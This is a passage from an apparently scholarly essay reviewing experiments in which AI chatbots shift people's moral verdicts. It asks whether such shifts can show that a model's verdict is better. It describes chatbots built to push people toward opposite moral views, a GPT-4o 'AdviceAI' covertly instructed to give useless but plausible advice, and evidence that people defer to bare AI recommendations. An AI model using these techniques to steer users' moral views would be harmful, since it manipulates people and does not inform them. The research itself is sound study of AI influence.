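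Tamura and colleagues do not break the reversals down by direction. At first, 35 people approved of pushing and 95 did not, so at least 13 of the 48 who reversed must have gone from condemning the push to approving of it. The other 35 reversals could have gone either way.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o to try to move people's moral views in opposite directions. One had deontological principles, which hold that morality consists of following rules, so some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other had utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In a separate validation study, they confirmed that each chatbot's answers reliably fitted its principles.

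In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so a utilitarian would accept it and a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, the benefits are too small to justify the harm, so both would reject it. The standard formulas turn a person's answers into two separate scores:

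U = R(agree) − R(conflict)

D = R(conflict) / (1 − U)

R(agree) is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the two theories agree, and R(conflict) is the share they reject when the theories conflict. Someone who rejects nine out of ten in the first group and five out of ten in the second has a utilitarian score (U) of 0.4 and a deontological score (D) of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Because the scores are separate, a person can score high on both.

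Lyu and colleagues report these scores on a common scale, with an average near 0 and a typical spread of about 1. Among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60. The average utilitarian score rose by almost the same amount, from −0.24 to 0.60, among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot. Two weeks later, the deontological average was 0.37 and the utilitarian average was 0.44, so the two groups had kept about 72% and 81% of their shifts.

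Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments and weren't just going along with the chatbot. Two weeks does seem too long for politeness alone to explain the shifts. But people who had deferred to the chatbot might also remember its verdicts, or a rule of thumb they had picked up from it. Shifts in both directions lasted, so persistence can't be a sign that people had reached the better view.

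The second experiment had 274 American participants and included a group that never talked to a chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67.

Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, ranging from compulsory vaccination to torturing terrorists for information. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The deontological chatbot's effect on deontological scores in turn lowered voting intentions for all 11 policies and agreement with ten. The largest drop in agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no reliable effect of this kind on any policy. The researchers' explanation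 is that passing a new policy means acting, and people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are.

Lyu and colleagues describe this as an effect on decision-making, but nobody cast a vote or made a decision with consequences. The policy results are also less certain than the shift in scores. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign the deontological scores, so something else may explain why people with higher scores liked the policies less.

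### Decisions that did not move

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) adapted the 2023 trolley experiment for 1,814 people in Japan, using arguments written by GPT-4, and compared their answers with those of 111 people who had received no advice. In the switch case, 50.5% of the unadvised group approved of the sacrifice, and advice moved people in both directions. In the bridge case, only 22.5% approved, and advice made no detectable difference. Ikeda had selected arguments that a panel of eight students found about equally persuasive, so the argument for pushing was not obviously a weaker piece of writing.

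Some decisions outside ethics were also hard to shift. Given a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, people followed ChatGPT's advice to wait but not its advice to take the money now. In another task, they chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice to pick the man made more people pick him, while advice to pick the woman had little effect. However, about 78% of the comparison group had already chosen her, so fewer people were left to persuade.

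Ikeda suggests that logical advice does little to change the negative feelings people have about pushing someone, and that Japanese participants may be especially resistant. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the results of Tamura and colleagues, whose Japanese participants reversed their verdicts at least as often in the bridge case as in the switch case. However, Tamura's participants spent longer with the argument than Ikeda's and read it aloud in front of an experimenter.

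The exclusions in the 2023 study may also explain part of the difference. Krügel and colleagues counted only people who remembered the advice, while Ikeda's averages probably include many who barely read it. Ikeda's comparison group also came from a separate, earlier survey. With only about a hundred people in each condition, he could have missed a modest effect.

### What if the model can win converts to either verdict?

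Evaluators could learn something about the likelihood ratio by having a model argue for one verdict with some people and for the opposite verdict with others. If one verdict is better but the two conversion rates are similar, the ratio is close to 1, and evaluators can tell this without knowing which verdict is better.

In the car example, 36 of the 80 people who first defended the seller (45%) came to condemn him. Suppose the same model now argues for the seller, and 48 of the 120 people who first condemned him (40%) change their minds. The conversion rate for the better verdict divided by the rate for the worse one is 45/40, or about 1.13, if the seller did act wrongly, and 40/45, or about 0.89, if he didn't. Even if he did, a conversion in a case like this would raise the probability that the model's verdict is better from 50% to only about 53%.

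None of these experiments provides the two rates that this calculation needs. The closest figures are the gains of 0.83 and 0.84 that Lyu and colleagues measured, but these are changes in average scores, not shares of dissenters. They suggest that the ratio is probably not far from 1 on dilemmas like these, as do Ikeda's switch case and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, in which 53 people moved towards both stricter and more lenient judgments.

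Unequal rates would be more interesting, but the verdict that won over more people wouldn't necessarily be the better one. Landes and colleagues gave 490 people in Britain advice from GPT-4o on everyday dilemmas and recorded their answers before and after. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. In this dilemma and one about a used car, advice to act out of self-interest moved answers about 18 points in that direction on a 100-point scale, while advice to be altruistic moved them only 6 to 11 points the other way. Yet people in an earlier study had rated the quality of the self-interested advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

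If evaluators treated the larger movement as a sign of the better verdict, they would have to recommend breaking the promise to the uncle. The larger movement is probably due to where people started. If most began on the altruistic side, they had further to move in the selfish direction. Evaluators could check this by comparing the share of dissenters who switch on each side instead of the average movement.

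The direction of an imbalance may also depend on the kind of advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that 6,896 people in 12 countries tended to adjust their judgments towards an AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. That could mean deontological verdicts are better, or just that people find them more agreeable.

### Are trolley cases too evenly balanced?

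A defender of the endorsement test could reply that people should change their verdicts in both directions on trolley cases, because there are serious reasons on each side. Someone who finds the choice close and has mostly thought about one side may reasonably change their verdict after hearing the other. Two people could even swap verdicts and both understand the problem better than before.

The evidence supports part of this reply. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, people who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Ikeda's participants shifted their judgments on the case that split them evenly, but not on the one most of them rejected. In *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (Jørgensen, 2023), Andreas Ostermaier, who worked on the 2023 study, says that people are easier to influence when they are less certain what to do.

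But this explanation doesn't make the conversions any more useful to the evaluators. If there are good reasons for both verdicts, a model can use them to win people over to either one, so the evaluators can't infer from its success which verdict is better, or whether either is. The endorsement test needs cases in which one side has stronger reasons. In those cases, the model should convert people to that side much more easily than to the other.

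There is little evidence on whether people who disagree with a model change their verdict when it argues, and the results are mixed. Most people condemn pushing in the bridge case, yet advice reversed the majority in one experiment and had no visible effect in another. People moved towards breaking the promise about the laptop, though they might have been expected to resist. Landes and colleagues chose that dilemma partly because the same advice had already worked in their first study, so we can't infer from it how often advice changes people's verdicts. None of the experiments tested a question as one-sided as whether to explode a nuclear bomb to save a child, and I would be surprised if a model changed many minds on that.

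However, evaluators would rarely need the endorsement test for such cases. They need it when a model and a person disagree, and recent models already agree with the majority on almost 90% of short moral cases. Many of the remaining disagreements are probably close calls, where a model seems most able to persuade people of either verdict.

The test looks more promising for cases like the gearbox, where people disagree at first but some of them may have overlooked an important consideration. Ruth had not considered that a warm afternoon would hide the fault. If people disagree because some of them missed this, a model defending the seller should struggle to win back anyone who has noticed it. These experiments did not test that prediction, because nobody chose dilemmas in which one side had missed something.

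## Does it matter whether people think the argument comes from an AI?

When Ruth reads the reply about the gearbox, she knows that an AI wrote it, and that could influence her whatever the reply contains. She may assume that a model trained on so much writing about ethics is probably right, or she may feel that a machine has no business telling people what is wrong. Researchers study such effects with source labels, in which they tell participants that a particular person or kind of source, such as an AI, wrote an argument.

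### What a source label can reveal

In a source-label experiment, everyone reads the same text and only the stated author varies. Suppose the evaluators find 400 people who think the seller did nothing wrong, and show them all the model's reply. They tell a random half that an AI wrote it and the other half that a person did. Suppose 45% of the first group and 30% of the second come to condemn the seller. Both groups read the same words, so the gap probably arose because people gave the AI more authority, which would mean some of them were deferring to it.

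The experiment only compares one label with another, so it can't show that the reasons alone changed people's minds, even if 45% of both groups switch. For example, 20% of dissenters might switch because of the argument, and another 25% might accept the word of any author, human or AI, who seemed to have thought about ethics. The label would then make no difference, even though more than half of the switches were deference.

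A null result can also occur because the AI label makes some people more willing to switch and others less, or because the experiment is too small to detect a difference. With 40 people in each group instead of 200, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points either way.

Naming an author with no special standing, such as another participant chosen at random, would be more informative than showing no label. If the reply persuaded just as many people with that author named, deference to expertise would be a much less likely explanation. Adding a group that sees no label doesn't solve the problem, since those people will form their own idea of who wrote the text.

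### When the label makes no difference

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed people messages about public policy that were labeled as AI-generated, labeled as human-written, or left unlabeled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that movement, on how accurate people thought the messages were, or on whether they intended to share them. Disbelief in the labels can't explain these results, because 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

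This is good evidence that people aren't much less persuaded by an argument when they think an AI wrote it, at least on policy questions. It doesn't show how much of the 9.74 points came from the reasons in the messages and how much from a general willingness to believe what one reads.

Labels can matter in other comparisons. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind* describes an experiment in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought the AI was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that the strength of the content may matter more than its apparent source, but the result for the expert label shows that a source's standing can still make it more persuasive.

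A field study with American military cadets comes closer to the endorsement test, because it recorded moral verdicts before and after advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 cadets work for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered a war scenario with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million).

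After cadets made a first choice, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians. Twenty cadets with a robot assistant (49%) and 10 with a human assistant (48%) changed their answer. The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended up back at their first choice.

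The similar results for the robot and the human are less conclusive than they look. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points either way. No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. The study also varied more than the label on the advice, since spending three months with a robot differs from spending three months with a person.

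More importantly for the endorsement test, cadets gave trust in their teammate as one reason for their choices, alongside outcomes, duties of protection and personal values, so some of them were apparently deferring. If they deferred to the robot and the human about equally, comparing the two could not reveal it. The second round of advice is better evidence of deference, because almost everyone who had changed their choice after one recommendation changed it again after the opposite one. However, every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, and a cadet who saw merit in both might also have changed twice.

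### Agreeing less with what seems to be AI

Other research suggests that people view a moral judgment less favorably when they believe it comes from an AI. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003). Each answer had a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer. The "impersonal" moral scenarios involved indirect harm, such as diverting a boxcar, and the "personal" ones involved direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge.

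Between February and May 2024, 230 other people each read about 46 of these answers, roughly half of them written by AI. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, earning a small bonus if they were right, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They identified the author correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

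The table shows how agreement varied with who wrote an answer and with who people thought wrote it, for the 153 readers who saw the models' answers in their original form. The numbers are Cohen's d, a measure of effect size in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Scenario | True author | Believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Human favoured (0.58) | Human favoured (0.67) |
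| Impersonal moral | No reliable difference (0.19) | Human favoured (0.31) |
| Personal moral | AI favoured (0.49) | Human favoured (0.50) |

In the hardest moral cases, people agreed more with answers that an AI had in fact written, but less with answers they thought an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues call the second pattern an anti-AI bias. They suggest that people see humans as their own group and AI as outsiders, and so favour answers they think a human wrote.

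But participants guessed the author instead of being told, so their opinion of an answer could have influenced their guess. They may have inferred that a person wrote the sensible answers and a machine wrote the cold ones. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that people may first agree with a judgment and then attribute it to a human, to avoid the discomfort of having preferred an AI's.

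The content of the answers could also explain why people agreed less with those they thought came from an AI. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement, and people also took them as a sign that an AI wrote the answer. If readers dislike an argument for killing one person to save five, and also think it sounds like a machine, they will agree less with "AI" answers even if they have nothing against AI. Separating these explanations would require labeling answers as human or AI at random.

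Readers may have agreed more with the AI's answers in personal cases because those answers more often matched the verdicts they already held. Davinci-003 endorsed direct harm less often than the human writers did, and most people reject direct harm. Participants didn't record their own verdicts first, so the study can't show whether the AI's justifications persuaded anyone who disagreed.

The two patterns also come largely from different models. In personal scenarios, the preference for AI answers was reliable for davinci-003 (0.67) but not for davinci-002 (0.31). The lower agreement with supposed AI answers was large for davinci-002 (0.84) and undetectable for davinci-003 (0.11). Both models are now several generations old. Garcia and colleagues expect the effect of believed authorship to carry over to newer models because it doesn't depend on how good the text is, but they say this still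 needs testing.

### Why argue with a machine?

In one set of experiments, people were receptive to arguments they believed came from an AI, although one would expect resistance if people distrust AI on moral questions. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes the experiments, which Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both conditions, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to change the person's mind.

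People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino and Jung's explanation is that people find it satisfying to change someone's mind, so they try less when they think they can't. Arguing also makes people think of reasons for their own view, so those who argue less do less to strengthen it.

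Three variations support this explanation. Tomaino reports that the AI label lost some of its advantage when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, which made them more argumentative. The same happened when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. The label gave no advantage when people read a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Also, a preference about exercise is much easier to give up than a moral verdict.

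These results complicate the usual interpretation of source-label experiments. If more people come to accept a verdict when the argument is labeled as an AI's, they may be treating the AI as more of an authority, or they may see no point in arguing with it. Ruth, for example, could accept the verdict on the seller without deciding that the model knows more about ethics than she does.

It's also unclear whether arguing less makes a second verdict better or worse. Someone who doesn't argue may miss a weakness that a rebuttal would have exposed, but someone busy defending a first answer may never consider the case against it. Rawls wanted judges who look for reasons on each side, which requires both raising objections and being open to the other view. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a transcript with few objections whether a dissenter was open-minded or passive.

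The effect of the AI label also depends on the format of the test. In the basic version, Ruth reads a single reply and can't respond, so by Tomaino's account the label should not reduce her resistance. It might if the evaluators let her chat with the model. The evaluators could then tell dissenters that the model will change its verdict if they give it a good reason, provided that this is true.

### Distrusted but influential

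People's opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to how much it influences them. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human. Yet in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, ChatGPT's advice influenced people's verdicts even when they were told it came from ChatGPT. Attributing the advice to a moral adviser instead made no meaningful difference to its effect.

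Similar gaps appear outside ethics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but their view of the advice did not change, and they were just as willing to use or share it. In another experiment, people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, especially when the supposed human was an expert. But a rating of how persuasive an argument seems doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's view.

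Part of the explanation is that a trust rating covers an adviser in general, including what it might say tomorrow, while a change of verdict concerns a single case, and Ruth can check some arguments for herself. She doesn't need to trust the model to see that a drive on a warm afternoon could not reveal a fault that appears on cold mornings. When she can check an argument this way, she can distrust the model and still be influenced by it, and her change of mind may be a sign of understanding.

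Other explanations are less favourable to the endorsement test. People often don't notice what influenced them, as the trolley experiment with ChatGPT suggested, so their stated distrust may not describe how they reacted to the advice. People with a low opinion of AI could even be more influenced by it, if they see it as a machine with a fixed position and don't bother to argue.

Comparing how much people trust AI and human advisers can also be misleading. Someone might rate their trust in a human expert at nine out of ten and in an AI at seven, but defer equally to both because they are willing to defer to any adviser they rate above six. Evaluators therefore can't rule out deference by showing that participants rated the model as less trustworthy than a human, or remove it by excluding people who say they trust AI.

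### What would blinding fix?

Evaluators could hide who wrote each argument, which is called blinding. They might collect arguments from several people and several models, truthfully tell dissenters that either a person or a model could have written each one, and reveal the authors only at the end. Nobody could then defer to an argument or dismiss it because it was labeled as AI-written. Blinding would also let evaluators compare a model's arguments with human ones on equal terms.

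Hiding that the argument comes from an AI could make switches substantially more informative if many people defer to AI as such. In the earlier example, 30% of dissenters deferred and 10% switched only for a good reason, so a switch raised the probability that the verdict was better to about 57%. If blinding cut the share who deferred to 15%, then 25% of dissenters would switch when the verdict was better and 15% when it was worse, and a switch would raise the probability to about 63%.

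Complete blinding is hard because people guess who wrote the text. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to be shorter and include occasional typos. This lowered the share of correct guesses to below 60%, which was still above chance, and participants still disagreed more with the answers they attributed to AI (0.40). Evaluators could edit every text to a similar length and style, and ask dissenters to guess the author after their second verdict. Asking earlier, as Garcia and colleagues did, may make people think about authorship instead of the argument. Analysing only those who guessed wrongly would bring back the problem Aronow and colleagues described, because the text itself affects who guesses correctly.

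Hiding that the argument comes from an AI would be even harder in a live conversation, because people could easily identify a partner that answers every objection within seconds with several paragraphs of facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Much of the advantage seemed to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages.

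Those results also point to a problem that blinding can't solve. If a model is more persuasive than people, it will remain so when nobody knows it is a model. An invented crash statistic would fool Ruth just as easily in an unsigned text. She might also defer to an anonymous author who sounds like an expert, and her switch would count in favor of whichever verdict that author defended. Evaluators would still need a two-sided control, in which the same model gives other dissenters arguments for the opposite verdict.

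## Is it the model's reasons that change people's minds?

People who don't know who wrote an argument may still accept its conclusion without thinking through its reasons. Ruth could accept the verdict of an unsigned reply about the gearbox because it sounds confident and well informed, without giving much thought to warm afternoons and cold mornings. To find out whether the reasons matter, researchers can keep a recommendation the same and change or remove the reasons for it. Two teams tried this with moral advice from ChatGPT and found that people followed a recommendation about as readily without an argument as with one. A third team reported that reasons made a large difference, but it is hard to tell exactly what that team measured.

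### Weighing an argument or relying on cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two ways a message can persuade. People may weigh the argument itself (central processing) or rely on cues such as the length of the message, how fluently it reads or who wrote it (peripheral processing).

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann gave some undergraduates more reason than others to care about a product, then showed them all a magazine advertisement for it. The advertisement contained either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary people. The strength of the arguments made more difference to the students who had more reason to care, while the celebrities made more difference to the others.

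If moral advice works the same way, someone about to sell a car with a bad gearbox will probably weigh the model's reasons more carefully than Ruth, who has no car to sell. Most participants in experiments on moral advice are volunteers judging invented cases, so the experiments may understate how much reasons matter to people with a real decision to make.

Central processing is not the same as moral understanding, because people can think carefully about a poor argument and still find it convincing. Ruth would be doing this if she thought carefully about the claim that it is wrong to make people angry and accepted it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examines whether the arguments Petty and Cacioppo called strong in their own materials also meet independent standards for a good argument.

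People can also use both kinds of processing at once. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who advises against buying an expensive mountain bike for a flat, paved ride to work. We might change our minds partly because the reasons are good and partly because we trust the friend. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge the division between the two kinds of processing and propose a single route to persuasion, in which an expert's opinion is one more piece of evidence. Evaluators don't have to settle that dispute, because they mainly need to know whether Ruth would have switched without the reasons.

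Suppose researchers show half of the dissenters the full reply about the gearbox and the other half only its verdict that the seller acted wrongly. If 45% of the first group and 15% of the second switch, the reasons probably account for most of the switching. If the figures are 45% and 43%, the reasons made little difference to how many people switched. Some people in the first group may still have switched because of the argument, even if they would have taken the model's word after seeing only the verdict. But equal rates would show that the verdict alone persuades as many people as the full reply, which is still a problem for the endorsement test.

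### Cutting the argument out of ChatGPT's advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran this comparison in May 2023, as a follow-up to their first trolley experiment. They reported it in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They used two answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, one in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and one against. Each answer contained a sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. For half of the participants, they deleted the argument and left the advice unchanged.

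All participants judged the bridge case. The experiment had eight conditions, because the advice could favour or oppose pushing the stranger, include an argument or not, and come from ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". The table shows the share of people who thought pushing was right.

| Stated adviser and advice | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
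| Moral advisor, for pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. ChatGPT's advice to push was slightly more effective without its argument. With about 170 people in each of those two groups, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 9 percentage points. Even at the most favourable end of that range, including the argument would have persuaded only about another 2% of participants.

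As in their first experiment, Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Of the 1,269 who passed this check, 681 had read advice for pushing and 588 advice against it. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each side, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, so the check may have excluded more people from one side than the other. That could distort the estimate of the advice's overall effect. The exclusions are less likely to explain why the argument made no difference, since people who remembered the advice had probably read it with some care.

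After giving their verdicts, participants rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of the adviser on scales from 0 to 6. Those who had read ChatGPT's argument found its advice more plausible than did those who had read only the recommendation (3.95 against 3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought the advice was from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than did those who thought it was from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19). However, they rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79).

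Krügel and colleagues explain these ratings as rationalisation. Choosing between two terrible options is distressing, so people welcome any advice that lets them escape the choice, and look for a justification afterwards. Someone who followed a moral advisor can point to the advisor's authority, but someone who followed a chatbot can't easily do that, so they decide that the argument must have been good.

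People may have found ChatGPT's advice plausible because they had already followed it, but the ratings are weak evidence for this. The researchers reject the opposite explanation, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible, because random assignment should have made the groups alike. But they compared only people who had followed the advice, and people chose for themselves whether to follow it. If people demand a better argument from a chatbot than from a moral advisor, those who follow the chatbot will be those who found its argument most convincing. Among everyone who read an argument, including those who rejected the advice, plausibility ratings differed much less (3.95 against 3.76).

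The bridge case is also a poor test of whether reasons influence people. Anyone who has read it already knows that pushing the stranger would save five lives and kill one person. If ChatGPT's argument mostly repeats this, readers lose very little information when the argument is deleted.

### Does a bad record make advice less persuasive?

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain to find out whether people defer to AI moral advice or respond to its reasons. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle a laptop when an online buyer offers $100 more. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. In the laptop case, the selfish advice was that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education and that the uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice was that keeping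 the promise builds trust and that the uncle's gratitude would be worth more than the money.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas, then marked on a 100-point slider what the person in each one should do. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice did. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

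If people defer to advisers they consider competent, an adviser with a terrible record should have less influence. The second experiment tested this with 490 people, who first judged one of two dilemmas and then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. For half of the participants, it was instructed to give useful advice, and for the other half, advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant asked the bad version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

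On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice 38 on average and the useless version's −33. Both groups then saw the same advice about their original dilemma, which they believed AdviceAI had just written, and judged the dilemma again. Selfish advice moved both groups about equally far. Altruistic advice moved the group with the useless version somewhat further, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

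The participants therefore did not follow AdviceAI's recommendation simply because they had decided it was trustworthy. When they rated its quality again at the end, the bad version's average had risen from −33 to about 1, which suggests they were willing to reassess it after one sensible reply. That reply influenced them, but this could have been because of its reasons or just because it looked like competent advice.

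### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third experiment was meant to separate these two possibilities. Another 663 people judged a dilemma, used the good version of AdviceAI, and then received a recommendation to act selfishly. A third of them saw the advice from the earlier experiments, which the researchers called "good reasons." Another third saw a recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma, which made the text about as long as the others but added no argument.

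The remaining participants saw the recommendation with absurd reasons. In the laptop dilemma, they read that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the uncle's price of $200, that aliens monitor the internet for fair laptop sales, and that fortune-telling squirrels had predicted a good outcome.

People who read the recommendation without reasons became about 7 points more selfish. Those who read the good reasons also became more selfish, and the two groups did not differ statistically significantly. Those who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way, against the recommendation.

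Participants' own accounts didn't match these results. They said the good reasons made them rethink their answers more than the bare recommendation did, and they rated those reasons as better support, but they weren't reliably more likely to change their answers. Most also said the AI had not affected their answer.

### Advice that seems good enough

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, accept it because the model gave it. They call this the "seems good enough" heuristic and compare it to how people use AI for computer code or a routine email, checking only that the result won't obviously go wrong.

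This would explain why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense didn't count against its later advice, since people were judging one reply at a time. It would also explain why a bare recommendation worked but talk of squirrels didn't. Something as odd as a sentient laptop can put readers off, but a plain retelling of the dilemma contains nothing that would.

This kind of deference is a problem for the endorsement test even though it isn't blind. If a model can write a respectable-looking reply for either verdict, people who defer in this way will accept whichever one it gives. Their check for obvious faults would help only when the worse verdict is so hard to defend that the model has to say something ridiculous, and people don't need much help with those cases.

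*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from four studies of moral advice. Wolff argues that advice mostly works as a peripheral cue, because it replaces a difficult moral question with the easier one of whether to follow a recommendation. More argument did not reliably make the advice more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so, particularly when the advice supported an unpopular option such as harming someone for the greater good. In the last study, people decided first and received advice afterwards, as in the endorsement test. They were more likely to change their decision when the advice opposed it, and how helpful they found the advice best predicted whether they followed it.

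Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Wolff found that AI and human advice were equally influential, and takes this as a sign that people were using advice as a shortcut. But the identity of the source is a classic peripheral cue, like the celebrities in the advertisement, so people who ignored it may have been concentrating on what the advice said. Wolff also found that altruistic advice and advice against causing harm influenced people more than selfish or utilitarian advice did. If people were following any recommendation to save effort, they should have followed all of them about equally.

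That pattern is also the reverse of what Landes and colleagues found in their second experiment, in which selfish advice moved people further. The results may differ because participants started from different positions or because the researchers chose different dilemmas. Either way, neither pattern reliably shows which kind of moral advice people find most convincing.

### Were the good reasons any good?

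The evidence that good reasons add nothing is weaker than the evidence that people follow bare recommendations. Landes and colleagues' results imply that a recommendation with good reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for the recommendation alone. The margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 4 points either way, so the reasons may have added nothing, or they may have added 7 points and doubled the effect. The researchers planned the experiment to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, or almost 9 points, which is more than the whole effect of the bare recommendation.

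It is also unclear how much of the 7 points the recommendation itself caused, because no group answered twice without advice. The participants' first answers were well towards the altruistic side, and some may have drifted towards the middle when they answered again. But answers moved in the opposite direction after the absurd reasons, which suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation.

A more basic problem is that the "good" reasons were not very good moral reasons. Landes and colleagues used only selfish advice in the third experiment, because it had produced the larger effect in the second, so they were comparing no reasons with an argument for breaking a promise to an uncle to make $100. In their first experiment, people had rated the selfish advice far lower than the altruistic advice. If the selfish reasons added little, participants may have seen that they were weak and given them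 little weight, as people should. To find out whether people respond to strong reasons, the researchers would need to remove the reasons from the altruistic advice too.

The text without reasons also implied a reason. It recommended selling the laptop for more money, then mentioned that the uncle had offered $200 and that the online buyer might pay $300. Readers could work out the main selfish reason, the extra $100, for themselves. As in the bridge case, the argument mostly spelled out a consideration already in the story.

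The reply about the gearbox is different because it includes a point Ruth has missed, that a drive on a warm afternoon could not reveal the fault. If the evaluators deleted that point, she might well keep her first verdict. People could defer when an argument contains nothing new to them and still respond to one that does. The experiments with the bridge and the laptop can't rule this out, since they didn't test reasons that people were likely to have overlooked.

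The advice was also only four sentences long, and participants couldn't question it. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote it, and the researchers generated each text once and corrected only minor punctuation errors. A current model might find better reasons or answer someone's particular objection. But its recommendations might also sound more authoritative when given without reasons, so a better model would not necessarily make people rely more on reasons.

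Experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues make it hard to assume that people who change their answers are responding to the argument. In both teams' experiments, a recommendation without an argument was enough to shift people's answers, and neither team found a clear benefit from adding reasons.

### When reasons seemed to matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people hear others give an unexpected answer before giving their own. In Russia, 165 participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. A control group answered without any influence. The others first heard answers from six actors on a video call, from what they thought was an AI, or from the same supposed AI with a sentence or two of justification.

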